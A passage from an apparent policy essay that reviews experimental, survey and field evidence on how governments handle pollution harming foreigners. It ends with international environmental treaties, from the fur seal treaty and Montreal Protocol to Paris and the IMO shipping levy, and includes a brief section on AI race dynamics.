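According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, other experiments have found the same collapse. People facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than people facing no threshold. Warning voters about a dangerous limit may therefore help even if scientists can't say exactly where it is, but the warning may not produce enough restraint to stay below the limit.

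### Choosing someone to negotiate

In theory, voters can gain by electing a negotiator who cares less about pollution than they do. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, tested for this by dividing groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. One person in each country played for all three, while the other two watched. Each group played three games in a row, in which it had to reach a target, as in the 2008 game. The researchers compared these groups with ordinary groups of six and of 18.

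The researchers picked the representatives for the first game at random, so voters hadn't had a chance to choose selfish ones. Even so, only 33% of these groups reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. Playing on behalf of others seems to have made people more competitive. The countries then held elections. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Before each election, all players said how they would play if elected. In the election after the second game, the winners' pledges were more selfish than those of the players as a whole.

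The experiment only partly supports the theory of strategic delegation, under which even voters who want a clean environment would be tempted to elect selfish representatives to gain an advantage in the negotiations. Players with fair pledges gave 78.9% of their votes to other fair players and only 14.6% to selfish ones, while selfish players mostly voted for selfish players. Most of the support for selfish representatives therefore came from selfish voters.

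Selfish representatives didn't always cause disaster. They usually contributed less than their share but enough to keep the target within reach, and fairer representatives often paid the difference to avoid losing everything. By the third game, fair representatives had made up the shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups. Without representatives, fair players did so in 13 of the 15 groups of six but only seven of the 15 groups of 18. The differences in success between the three set-ups were not statistically significant, so this isn't strong evidence for or against using representatives. It does suggest that a selfish government can sometimes rely on fairer ones to prevent a disaster that threatens them all.

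*Providing global public goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2014) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 126 students in Munich. Nine players formed three groups of three, and each player had 20 points a round. Every point put into the common fund grew to 1.5 points, which all nine shared. Players contributed an average of 9.6% of their points when they decided for themselves, and 48.3% when each group elected a delegate to decide for its three members.

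Incentives explain part of this difference. A single player got back a sixth of a point for each point they contributed, while a group of three got back half a point, so a delegate acting for the group had less reason to free ride, but still had some. Delegates could also have made the other two members of their group contribute everything while contributing nothing themselves, but they rarely did. In about 85% of their decisions, all three members contributed the same amount.

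Delegates were fair to their own voters but less generous to other groups. Those who found that their group had contributed more than average usually cut its contribution in the next round. Voters were less likely to re-elect a delegate who had contributed more than the other delegates. Over the 18 rounds, contributions fell from about 60% of the players' points to about 35%.

Public pressure can have a similar effect. In another climate game, Iris et al. (2015) let team members send messages to the delegate who was playing for them. The messages did not directly affect anyone's payoff, but they lowered contributions because delegates tended to follow whichever teammate wanted to contribute less. A government that worries most about its angriest voters might also contribute less.

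Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. A study described by SNIS compares India and South Africa in the climate talks of 2005 to 2009, when rich countries wanted developing countries to share more information about their emissions. South Africa's public was fairly moderate, and its negotiators were able to compromise. India took a harder line. When its environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, tried to use greater openness to improve cooperation in 2009, he met heavy criticism at home. The study compares only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

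### What people say they would pay

Surveys suggest that many people would accept some cost. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk arranged interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. According to Eco-Business' *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’*, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more. In the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62% said they would pay, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth.

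It is hard to tell from these answers how much people care about foreigners. Respondents would benefit from a stable climate too, and people in hot countries, who have more to fear from warming, were more willing to pay. Support for helping other countries is better evidence against condition 6. *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands* finds strong support for climate aid from rich, high-emitting countries to poor ones. But people who support aid may not support restraint, since a country could pay for sea walls abroad and go on emitting as much as before.

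What people say can also differ greatly from what they do. Kevin Tiede and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, as Milligan (2026) reports in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*. In one survey, 37% said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to WWF, an environmental charity, but only 4% did so when they had the chance.

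This gap doesn't prove that voters would reject a climate tax. As in the earlier example of cleaner cars, a donor pays alone, while a voter who supports a tax knows that others will have to pay too. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more restrained when a vote bound everyone, so donations may understate support for a tax. Tiede adds that people might have given more with more time or a choice of where their money went. Survey answers probably overstate support, because nobody has to pay anything. Support for a tax costing 1% of income could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

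People also underestimate others' stated willingness to contribute. In the 125-country survey, people guessed on average that 43% of others in their country would give 1% of their income, when 69% said they would. Correcting such guesses may not raise donations, even though people who expect others to contribute are more likely to contribute themselves. When Tiede's team told some people that 68% of participants were willing to donate, those people said they were more willing to give, but their actual donations did not noticeably change. Participants had underestimated how many others would say they were willing to donate but overestimated how many did, guessing 23% when the actual figure was 4%.

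Officials may make the same mistake. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports a survey of 191 people who attended the assembly in 2024, who underestimated the public's willingness to pay. A government could therefore reject a treaty that its voters would have accepted. But few people actually donated in Tiede's survey, so some of this pessimism may be justified.

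### Other countries' behaviour and the terms of a treaty

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found that people in China and the United States became more supportive of further action at home when they learned that other countries were reducing their emissions. Their survey experiments gave different information to randomly chosen groups and compared the answers. If voters cared only about getting a good deal for themselves, this news might have made them less supportive, since they could free ride on other countries' cuts.

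News that other countries were increasing their emissions had a less predictable effect. Whether people wanted their own country to do the same depended on which country was responsible and on how their own country had behaved in the past. This makes condition 4 less of a political obstacle than it might seem, because a rival's bad behaviour doesn't always destroy support for restraint, though it might when people particularly distrust that rival.

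In a research project described by SNIS, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve's team showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States proposed climate agreements whose features varied at random. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. The effects were similar in all four countries.

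The preference for low costs fits condition 6, but the preference for penalties suggests that voters might accept some enforcement against their own country. They could also expect the penalties to fall on others. In either case, the most popular treaty would have many members and require little of each. Barrett's models predict the same kind of treaty, which would not reduce pollution much.

The same project included a public goods game with 8,500 people in the four countries. People contributed more when the researchers led them to expect more cooperation from others. The effect was strongest among the roughly half of participants who generally matched what others did. Experiments with students often find the same pattern. This sample was representative of the public, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to students.

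### Whether voters are as narrow as condition 6 assumes

Condition 6 is too pessimistic if it means that voters care nothing about people outside their electorate. In Hauser's game, most people gave up money for players who could never repay them, which purely selfish people would not do. But people's willingness to sacrifice often depends on whether others do the same. Such voters may oppose acting alone but support a treaty that requires the same sacrifice. Their government would look selfish until a treaty was available, and perhaps afterwards if important countries stayed out.

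This distinction affects what might change a government's policy. Telling such voters more about the suffering of the orchard's owner may do little, because they already care about her. They need assurance that other countries will also fit filters. Where a river or prevailing wind carries pollution only one way, though, the other country may have no equivalent sacrifice to make. A payment from the harmed state might then be the best substitute, since it would share the cost.

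The experiments are weaker evidence about large sacrifices. Students in the Munich experiment earned about €22 each, and those in Engel and Rockenbach's earned about €10 to €11. Someone who gives up €5 might vote differently if a new rule threatened her job at a smelter. Most of the games also divide the cost of restraint fairly evenly, while environmental rules often cost a few people a great deal. Those people can organise and lobby, which none of the games includes. A government might therefore neglect foreigners even when most of its voters would prefer it not to.

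The games also leave out nationality. In Engel and Rockenbach's experiment, the bystanders were participants at the same German university as the active players, who still ignored the harm to them until the vote. People may well care less about strangers in another country. On balance, the evidence supports condition 6 better as a prediction about governments that have to act alone than as a description of what voters want.

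### Applying the results to frontier AI

These experiments and surveys tested pollution, climate policy or abstract games. None of the games offers a prize for getting ahead of the other players, which is an important feature of competition over AI. Yet people in several of the games disliked falling behind even when their rank earned them nothing. Voters may be much less willing to accept restraint on AI than on carbon emissions if they believe that the first country to build a very powerful AI system would dominate the others.

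Uncertainty could make this worse. Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system would have to be before people could lose control of it, so each country could tell itself that one more improvement was probably safe, as in the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game where the threshold was uncertain. An agreed test for dangerous abilities might help by giving countries a definite limit, provided they trusted the test. The partial vote also suggests that if the harm from AI were irreversible, an agreement that left out one leading developer might only delay it.

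If a poll found that 70% of people in a country wanted AI development to slow down, it wouldn't show whether voters cared about people abroad. They may be worried about their own jobs or safety, which would still give the government a domestic reason to act. The question might also fail to mention any drawbacks. In a more useful survey, researchers would mention a drawback, such as slower economic growth, and tell one randomly chosen group that China was pressing ahead and another that China had accepted the same limits. If support was much higher in the second group, the main obstacle would be distrust of China. If support was low in both, slower growth would be a likelier explanation. To test condition 6 directly, researchers would also have to vary whether the people at risk lived at home or abroad.

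## Measured pollution at borders, in democracies and after rules tighten

To test condition 6 outside the laboratory, researchers need a harm that falls sometimes at home and sometimes abroad while the government stays the same, such as river pollution. Suppose sewage does its damage evenly over the 50 kilometres downstream of the pipe. Four fifths of the damage falls in the source state if the pipe is 40 kilometres upstream of a border, but only a tenth does if it is 5 kilometres upstream. A government that cares only about its own people will be strict about the first pipe and may ignore the second, so the water should get dirtier as the river approaches the border.

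### Rivers between countries

Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, used readings from a United Nations monitoring network to compare pollution in international and domestic rivers. Sigman found signs of free riding in biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that bacteria use as they break down waste in the water. Sewage raises BOD, and the effect can travel a fair distance downstream. The results suggest free riding may add substantially to pollution in international rivers, but the estimates are sensitive to whether the analysis allows for fixed differences between countries.

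These differences matter because a country with poor sewage works might have mostly international rivers. A simple comparison would then make the border look like the cause of pollution that came from poor sewage treatment. Comparing rivers only within the same country avoids this mistake, but it can hide free riding. If a government sets one lax standard for all its rivers because most of the harm falls abroad, its domestic rivers will be as dirty as its international ones, and the comparison will show no difference.

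Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, points out that selective reporting could bias the readings, since upstream countries have a reason to report only their cleaner water and downstream countries only their dirtier water. This second study used 73 monitoring stations, more than half of them in Europe, to test whether countries that trade heavily pollute each other's rivers less. Trade might help because a downstream country can hide a payment for cleaner water inside another deal. Outside the European Union, doubling trade as a share of the upstream country's economy was associated with about 10% less BOD at stations below the border. Sigman calls the effect small and not especially robust.

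Large dams are harder for a country to hide than bad water samples. In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) studied major dams around the world and found more of them in areas some distance upstream of foreign countries. This fits the idea that countries take water with little regard for people downstream. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce the effect. Geography could instead explain any such pattern, since mountains often provide both good dam sites and national borders.

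### Borders that moved

Brazil's counties often split, which helps separate the effect of borders from the effect of geography. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. After a split, a monitoring station that was 30 kilometres from the nearest county border may be only 5 kilometres from one, although the river and the land around it haven't changed. Some people downstream no longer vote for the same mayor as people upstream. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) used these changes to study 5,989 quarterly readings from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream stations.

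They found that BOD rises by 1.5% to 3% for each kilometre closer a river gets to the border where it leaves the county. At the lower rate, BOD would be about 35% higher at the border than 20 kilometres upstream. Once the river enters the next county, pollution falls by about 3% per kilometre, though this estimate is less precise. The river breaks down some of the waste, and the second county apparently allows less new pollution at its upstream end. Each extra border between two stations adds about 3% to pollution.

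Counties can produce this pattern without deciding to harm anyone. They control building near rivers and can fine polluters. Satellite images of lights at night show more new settlement near rivers in the downstream parts of counties. Local governments probably tolerate housing without proper sewers there because most of the waste soon flows into another county.

The main weakness is that counties don't split at random. A fast-growing town might produce more sewage and also want its own government. Lipscomb and Mobarak checked for this by pretending that the splits had happened a few years earlier. Pollution didn't rise towards the future borders in those years. An extra imaginary border seemed to add about 2%, but the estimate wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. When they controlled for the decision to split and relied on how far each split had moved the borders, the effect of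 an extra border grew to about 5%, but the rise per kilometre was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that more borders mean more pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence about how pollution rises towards a border.

These counties were all in Brazil, and the ones the study compared were in the same state. Some people downstream had recently lived in the same county as the people upstream. So a government may neglect people simply because they vote elsewhere, even if they are fellow citizens. A shared authority did not prevent this neglect. The effect was weaker where counties could cooperate more easily, which Lipscomb and Mobarak judged partly by whether a committee existed for the whole river basin and partly by the mayors' political affiliations. Condition 5 may therefore be too narrow, since an authority that could bind the governments concerned still has to use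 its power.

The United States has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Most federal environmental laws let states take over enforcement. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman, 2004) examined the effect on rivers when states did this under the Clean Water Act. According to Lipscomb and Mobarak, the study found that water quality downstream of these states was 4% worse, at a cost of $17 million a year. That is a very small sum for such a rich country.

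### Provinces without elections

Chinese provincial leaders, who do not face competitive elections, also seem to favour their own side of the border. In 2001 China's central government ordered provinces to reduce pollution. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) tracked industry in counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. After the order, the most downstream county in a province had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties. The paper also found that officials there were more lenient in collecting pollution fees, and that private firms contributed more to the difference than state-owned or foreign ones. A province could apparently meet its target while letting its dirtiest industry gather where the river would carry the waste away. The main estimate measures industrial activity, not water quality, so it doesn't show how much dirtier the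 rivers became.

The central government later changed the criteria for promoting local officials to reward those who reduced pollution at river borders. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, found that water at these borders improved on the measures that counted towards promotion but not on the others. Officials had evidently been able to reduce at least some of this pollution before, and had failed to do so partly because they lacked a motive. That only the rewarded measures improved suggests that they cared more about promotion than about people downstream.

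Payments can also give upstream polluters a reason to cut pollution. Chen, Graff Zivin and colleagues, in *Combating Crossborder Externalities*, studied a Chinese scheme of payments between upstream and downstream provinces, some of which depended on results. The scheme reduced the pollution that crossed provincial boundaries, and upstream firms sharply cut their emissions, especially in heavily polluting industries. These payments are much like the payment of 20 in the earlier filter example. Unlike independent states, however, the provinces had a central government that could hold both sides to the bargain. Köppel and Sprinz find that legally binding agreements between upstream and downstream European countries improved water quality more than non-binding ones from 1990 to 2007.

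China's 20% and Brazil's 3% can't be compared to show that elections reduce cross-border pollution, because the first measures polluting activity in a particular county and the second measures how much dirtier the water gets with each extra border. Together, though, the studies suggest that condition 6 should cover more than voters and organised interests. Officials seem to respond to whoever can keep them in office or promote them. In Brazil those people are local voters and in China they are higher officials, and people downstream are usually neither.

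### Whether democracies do better

Bernauer and Kuhn (2010) asked whether democracies that trade and sign treaties with one another are less likely to send pollution across each other's borders. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer 2009) cites that work in its review of earlier research and describes democracy's effect on cross-border environmental problems as less clear than its effect on domestic ones.

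Bättig and Bernauer's own study of climate change compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004, using ratings of political rights from Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses democracy worldwide. They measured what governments promised and what happened to emissions. Their statistical models allowed for other differences between countries, such as exposure to climate change and openness to trade, and most also allowed for income. The table converts their estimates into the effect of moving from the least democratic score, which was China's, to the most democratic, which was Canada's. All measures run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a greater contribution to protecting the climate.

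| Measure | Effect of moving from least to most democratic |
|---|---|
| Political commitment | +19 points |
| Low carbon dioxide emissions per person | +6 points |
| Slow growth in emissions per person | +1.5 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Emissions relative to income, and their trend | −14 points |

Democracies clearly made stronger commitments, but democracy's effect on emissions, which Bättig and Bernauer call ambiguous, could be good, bad or negligible depending on the measure. The most negative result is the least reliable, because that measure depended mainly on how much oil, gas and coal a country produced.

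Bättig and Bernauer's measure of commitment explains part of the gap. A country scored well if it quickly ratified the UN's climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, sent in its latest national report on time and paid its contributions to the convention's secretariat. A government can do all of this without closing any power stations. When Bättig and Bernauer compared commitments with emissions, rich and democratic countries were particularly likely to do better on commitments than on emissions. One would expect this if voters like to see their government join a treaty but don't want to pay much to carry it out.

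Transport may be part of the reason. A few hundred power stations are much easier to regulate than millions of drivers, and an elected government may be reluctant to restrict driving. In Bättig and Bernauer's data, democracy made no clear difference to emissions from electricity and heat, but emissions from transport grew faster in more democratic countries. The transport result was only weakly significant and covered just 107 countries.

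Studies from before 2009 also reached conflicting results on emissions. Midlarsky found that democracies emitted more carbon dioxide per person in a sample of 98 countries in 1990. Gleditsch and Sverdrup found that they emitted less in a sample of 108 countries in the same year. Li and Reuveny, using data on 143 countries from 1961 to 1997, found that the result depended on how they measured democracy. Corruption may account for some of the disagreement. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018), Marina Povitkina found that more democratic countries had lower emissions only where corruption was low.

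The evidence on promises is more consistent. Jana von Stein's study of 140 countries from 1992 to 2005 also found that democracies tended to take part more in the formal climate agreements. Von Stein has suggested elsewhere that democracies keep more of their international promises because they make only ones they know they can keep. Bättig and Bernauer's results suggest otherwise for climate change, but their data end before the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits took effect, so some governments may not yet have acted on their promises.

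Their results also fit poorly with condition 2. In Rodrik's formula, a small country gains almost nothing from its own emission cuts, so it should do less than a large one. Bättig and Bernauer found almost no correlation between a country's size and its performance on climate change. Countries that faced greater changes in temperature and rainfall didn't do more either. Some small countries may have been more generous than the formula assumes, or few countries of any size may have been doing much in this period. A large change in climate also doesn't necessarily cause large damage. Still, the amount of harm at home seems to have affected climate policy less than it affected river pollution, perhaps because voters take more interest in sewage on their own riverbank than in a forecast for the end of the century.

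### Borders compared with total emissions

From 1990 to 2004, greenhouse gas emissions per person fell by an average of 4.6% a year in North Korea and rose by 1.8% a year in Norway, although Norway scored far higher on political commitment. North Korea's collapsing economy is a much likelier explanation for its decline than greater concern for foreigners. A country's total emissions also depend on its wealth, weather and underground fuels. Even when a government deliberately allows high emissions, its motive may be indifference to foreigners or fear that its industry will leave.

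Comparing pollution at different distances from a border can rule out many of these explanations. Suppose a county enforces its rules strictly 40 kilometres upstream of the border but hardly at all 5 kilometres upstream. The county has the same voters, income and mayor in both places. Factories could leave either place, so fear of losing them doesn't explain why officials are more lenient near the border. The most obvious remaining difference is who drinks the water. Differences in terrain and population could still mislead researchers, which is why Brazil's moving borders are useful.

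Sigman's study of decentralised environmental policy compared a pollutant that travels between regions with one that stays local. After allowing for fixed differences between places, greater decentralisation was associated with higher levels of only the pollutant that travels. If local governments were simply bad at controlling pollution, levels of both should have been higher.

But border studies can't always measure indifference. They show that a government gives outsiders less weight than its own people, though outsiders may still count for something. Researchers also can't apply the method to carbon dioxide. A tonne emitted in the middle of a country does the same harm abroad as a tonne emitted at its edge, so there is no cleaner stretch to compare with the border.

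### Industry that moves when rules tighten

Condition 4 is that other states can undo a state's restraint, and something similar happened within China when rules tightened on the Yangtze. Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that the rules varied in strictness along the river and pushed economic activity upstream. Polluting activity concentrated there and did more harm to people downstream.

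Suppose a factory near the mouth of a river discharges its waste past 1 million people. After a new rule, it moves upstream and discharges the same waste past 5 million. Moving can therefore leave people worse off than if there had been no rule. If the factory emitted carbon dioxide instead, moving without changing its emissions would only cancel the rule's benefit.

Moving within a country is fairly easy because a firm pays no tariffs and keeps many of the same customers, but production can also move across a national border. In 2009 the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead, which mostly affected plants that recycle batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that airborne lead fell sharply near these plants, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and recycling plants in Mexico increased production. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants then had worse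 health at birth than those born slightly further away. The rule protected Americans by moving part of the harm to people who had no vote on it. The study covers one particularly mobile industry, so its results can't be applied to manufacturing as a whole.

Looking at trade more broadly, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that countries with binding commitments under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon from countries without them, counting the emissions from making the imported goods. This isn't a leakage rate of 8%, because leakage is measured against a country's emission cuts at home. If a country's imports from such places had contained 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, an 8% rise would add 4 million tonnes. Leakage would then be 20% if the country had cut 20 million tonnes at home, and 80% if it had cut only 5 million. The estimate also covers a period when China's exports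 grew enormously for other reasons, and even careful statistics may not completely separate that growth from the protocol's effect.

Whether an industry moves depends partly on how much the rule adds to its costs. Suppose a rule costs producers $10 a tonne. That is half a percent of the price of a metal that sells at $2,000 a tonne, and few owners would abandon a working smelter to save it. It is 10% of the price of cement that sells at $100 a tonne. But cement is heavy and cheap, so if importing a tonne costs an extra $30, local producers can pay for the rule and still keep their customers. Used batteries cost much less to ship relative to their value, and Mexico already had plants to recycle them.

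A company that has already paid for a furnace may run it for decades under a rule it dislikes, then build the next one in another country. Studies that cover only the first few years after a rule takes effect therefore tend to underestimate relocation. But an industry that needs a particular mine, port or power supply may stay even when it has to replace its equipment.

Governments may avoid regulating even when little of their industry would leave. Bättig and Bernauer found that countries more open to trade made weaker climate commitments, which they interpret as a sign that competition discourages regulation. They found no clear link between trade and emissions per person. The result could have other causes, because trade affects politics and the economy in many ways. But if fear of competition is the cause, condition 4 could hold back an industry's regulators even if no factories move.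 The review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, so that fear may be exaggerated in many industries.

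## What international environmental agreements have achieved

A government that fears losing industry to other countries might regulate if those countries agreed to regulate too. Environmental treaties are supposed to provide that assurance without a world government, but many have done little. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* quotes Lynton Caldwell's judgement that, with one exception, the conservation agreements countries negotiated before 1970 made little difference to the state of fisheries and wildlife.

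### Four countries and one herd of seals

The exception was the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty. Fur seals bred on Russian and American territory but spent much of their time at sea, where Canadian and Japanese hunters killed them wastefully. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom, acting for Canada, banned hunting at sea. Russia and the United States could then manage the seals that bred on their land. In return they gave Canada and Japan part of each year's catch, set at 15% in the 1957 version of the treaty. Officials from any member could search another member's ships and arrest the crew. If a member broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty.

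That threat was probably believable because there were only four members. If one went back to hunting at sea, the treaty was worth little to the other three, so they had less reason to continue without that member than the nine loyal states had in the earlier pollution example. The members also had something valuable to share, whereas most pollution treaties only divide up costs.

### The Montreal Protocol

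Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they revised the protocol to ban 20 ozone-depleting substances, with few exceptions, by the end of the century.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 what the protocol was worth to the United States:

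| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US carries out the protocol alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All members carry it out | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the country would still have gained. Other countries' cuts were worth a further $2,202 billion to Americans, so the government also had a strong reason to persuade them to join. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so the figures depend heavily on how one values those lives. The study appeared a year after the United States signed, so its findings can explain the decision to sign only if officials already believed something similar.

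Limiting CFCs was cheap because chemical companies could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, so American producers had already lost that market. If Congress was likely to restrict other uses too, these companies had reason to prefer a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors.

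The protocol penalized nonmembers mainly by restricting trade. Members stopped trading with them in CFCs and in products containing CFCs, and the protocol also provided for a ban on products made with CFCs. A refrigerator factory therefore gained less by moving to a nonmember country, because it could not sell its refrigerators to members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. A country wants to join if most of its trading partners have joined, but it may prefer to stay out if few have. The trade restrictions were therefore useful largely because the United States and Western Europe were members from the start.

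For poorer countries, the likely benefits were smaller and the costs harder to meet. The 1990 revision set up a fund to cover their "incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If an Indian factory had to spend $2 million to stop using CFCs, for example, the fund could pay that amount. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. In a 2022 assessment, UN agencies and other scientific bodies found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. They expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. Members have sometimes failed to enforce the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the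 increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the emissions without relying on China's own reports because they could measure the chemical in the air.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful global environmental treaty, but how much of that success it caused is disputed. FAO concludes from the American figures that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have done without it. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler reached a similar view in 1997, after finding that early cuts followed the pattern expected of countries acting in their own interests. Both conclusions are most convincing for rich countries in the first few years. Poorer countries were using more CFCs each year and had much less to gain by stopping alone, which supports Barrett's view that a treaty was needed to bring them in. Without their cuts,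 rich countries would have lost much of what they gained.

### Acid rain in Europe

Hardin gave acid rain as an example of a harm that governments would find extremely difficult to deal with across borders. By 1980, most of the sulphur that fell on Norway came from other countries, including Britain, which lies upwind. European countries signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, and 21 countries followed it with the Helsinki Protocol in 1985. They promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain and Poland, two of the largest polluters, did not join. The protocol had no trade penalties and paid nobody to join, though a shared monitoring network estimated how much sulphur each country sent to the others.

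West Germany was at first as reluctant as Britain. It changed sides in 1982, when Germans became alarmed that acid rain was killing their own forests. Its government then ordered power stations to fit expensive filters and pressed the rest of Europe to do the same. Scientists later concluded that the forests were in less danger than people had feared. When much of the harm from pollution falls at home, public concern can lead a government to restrain it, even if voters overestimate the harm.

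Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by about three quarters between 1990 and 2011. In 2005, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested whether the Helsinki Protocol had helped reduce emissions. Countries that ratified it made large cuts, but they had mostly promised what they were going to do anyway. The protocol had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for countries already inclined to cut being more likely to join.

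Britain's emissions fell too. The country switched many power stations from coal to cheaper gas, and a 1988 European Community law required it to cut sulphur from its large existing plants by 60% by 2003. Unlike the protocol, this law was enforceable in court. Britain did join a later treaty, signed in 1994, that gave each country a different target based partly on where its pollution did damage. Hardin's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, but the cuts owed a lot to damage at home, cheap gas and an authority above the states, all of which are consistent with his argument.

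### Kyoto and Paris

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits that would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was well above its target. A country that missed its target faced a tighter limit in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by withdrawing.

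All 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period (2008–2012) formally complied, according to Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016). Nine of them emitted more than they had promised and made up the difference with credits from other countries. As a group, the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But the researchers attributed 2.2 billion tonnes of this to "hot air", the surplus that former communist countries received because their targets were far above what they emitted after their economies collapsed.

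The protocol may still have had some effect. Aichele and Felbermayr found that binding commitments reduced emissions within a country by about 7%. But the emissions from making the goods its people consumed did not fall, which suggests that much of the reduction came from emissions moving abroad.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to choose a stronger target every five years. Members must submit a target but have no legal duty to meet it and face no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. Harstad treats the move from Kyoto to Paris as a shift from narrow, deep agreements towards broad, shallow ones.

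According to a 2023 report by the UN Environment Programme, the policies in force when countries adopted the Paris Agreement would have raised world emissions by 16% by 2030. By 2023 the projected rise had fallen to 3%. The prices of solar panels and batteries fell steeply over the same period, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policies that began before 2015. The Paris targets may have encouraged governments to use the cheaper technology, but we cannot observe what would have happened without the agreement. Vasilopoulos (2026) reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that current policies would still lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with the agreement's upper limit of 2°C.

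The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in early 2021. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, on which both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement depend.

In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall agreement for the first time since 2009. The United States did not attend. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any mention of phasing out fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that left it out. Countries adopted some decisions on separate matters, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil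 fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Earlier commitments remain in force. Because the summit works by consensus, a few countries can block a strong text, and in this case countries that wanted a stronger text also blocked a weak one.

### A carbon price for ships

International shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, mostly outside any country's territory. An owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, so a country that imposes strict rules only on ships under its own flag may lose those ships to other registries. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, makes rules for ships everywhere.

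In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. Ships would have to meet two levels of targets for cleaner fuel from 2028 to 2035. Those that missed them would buy "remedial units", and the money would help reward cleaner ships and support poorer countries. Formal adoption needed two thirds of the votes. The rules would then have bound even the countries that voted against them, unless a third of the members, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage, objected. This procedure is unusually close to the majority rule among states that Harstad discusses.

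The vote never took place, because in October 2025 members approved a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year, by 57 votes to 49. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee. A voting rule can bind a powerful country only if the other countries feel free to outvote it.

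Talks resumed in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) put the number of supporters at 55 to 59 in May. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, described a bloc of similar size that wanted to reopen the negotiations. The US government counted among its partners Liberia and Panama, whose large fleets could matter if opponents tried to block the rules by tonnage. By September, observers thought at least two thirds of countries supported a central system of pricing and rewards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*.

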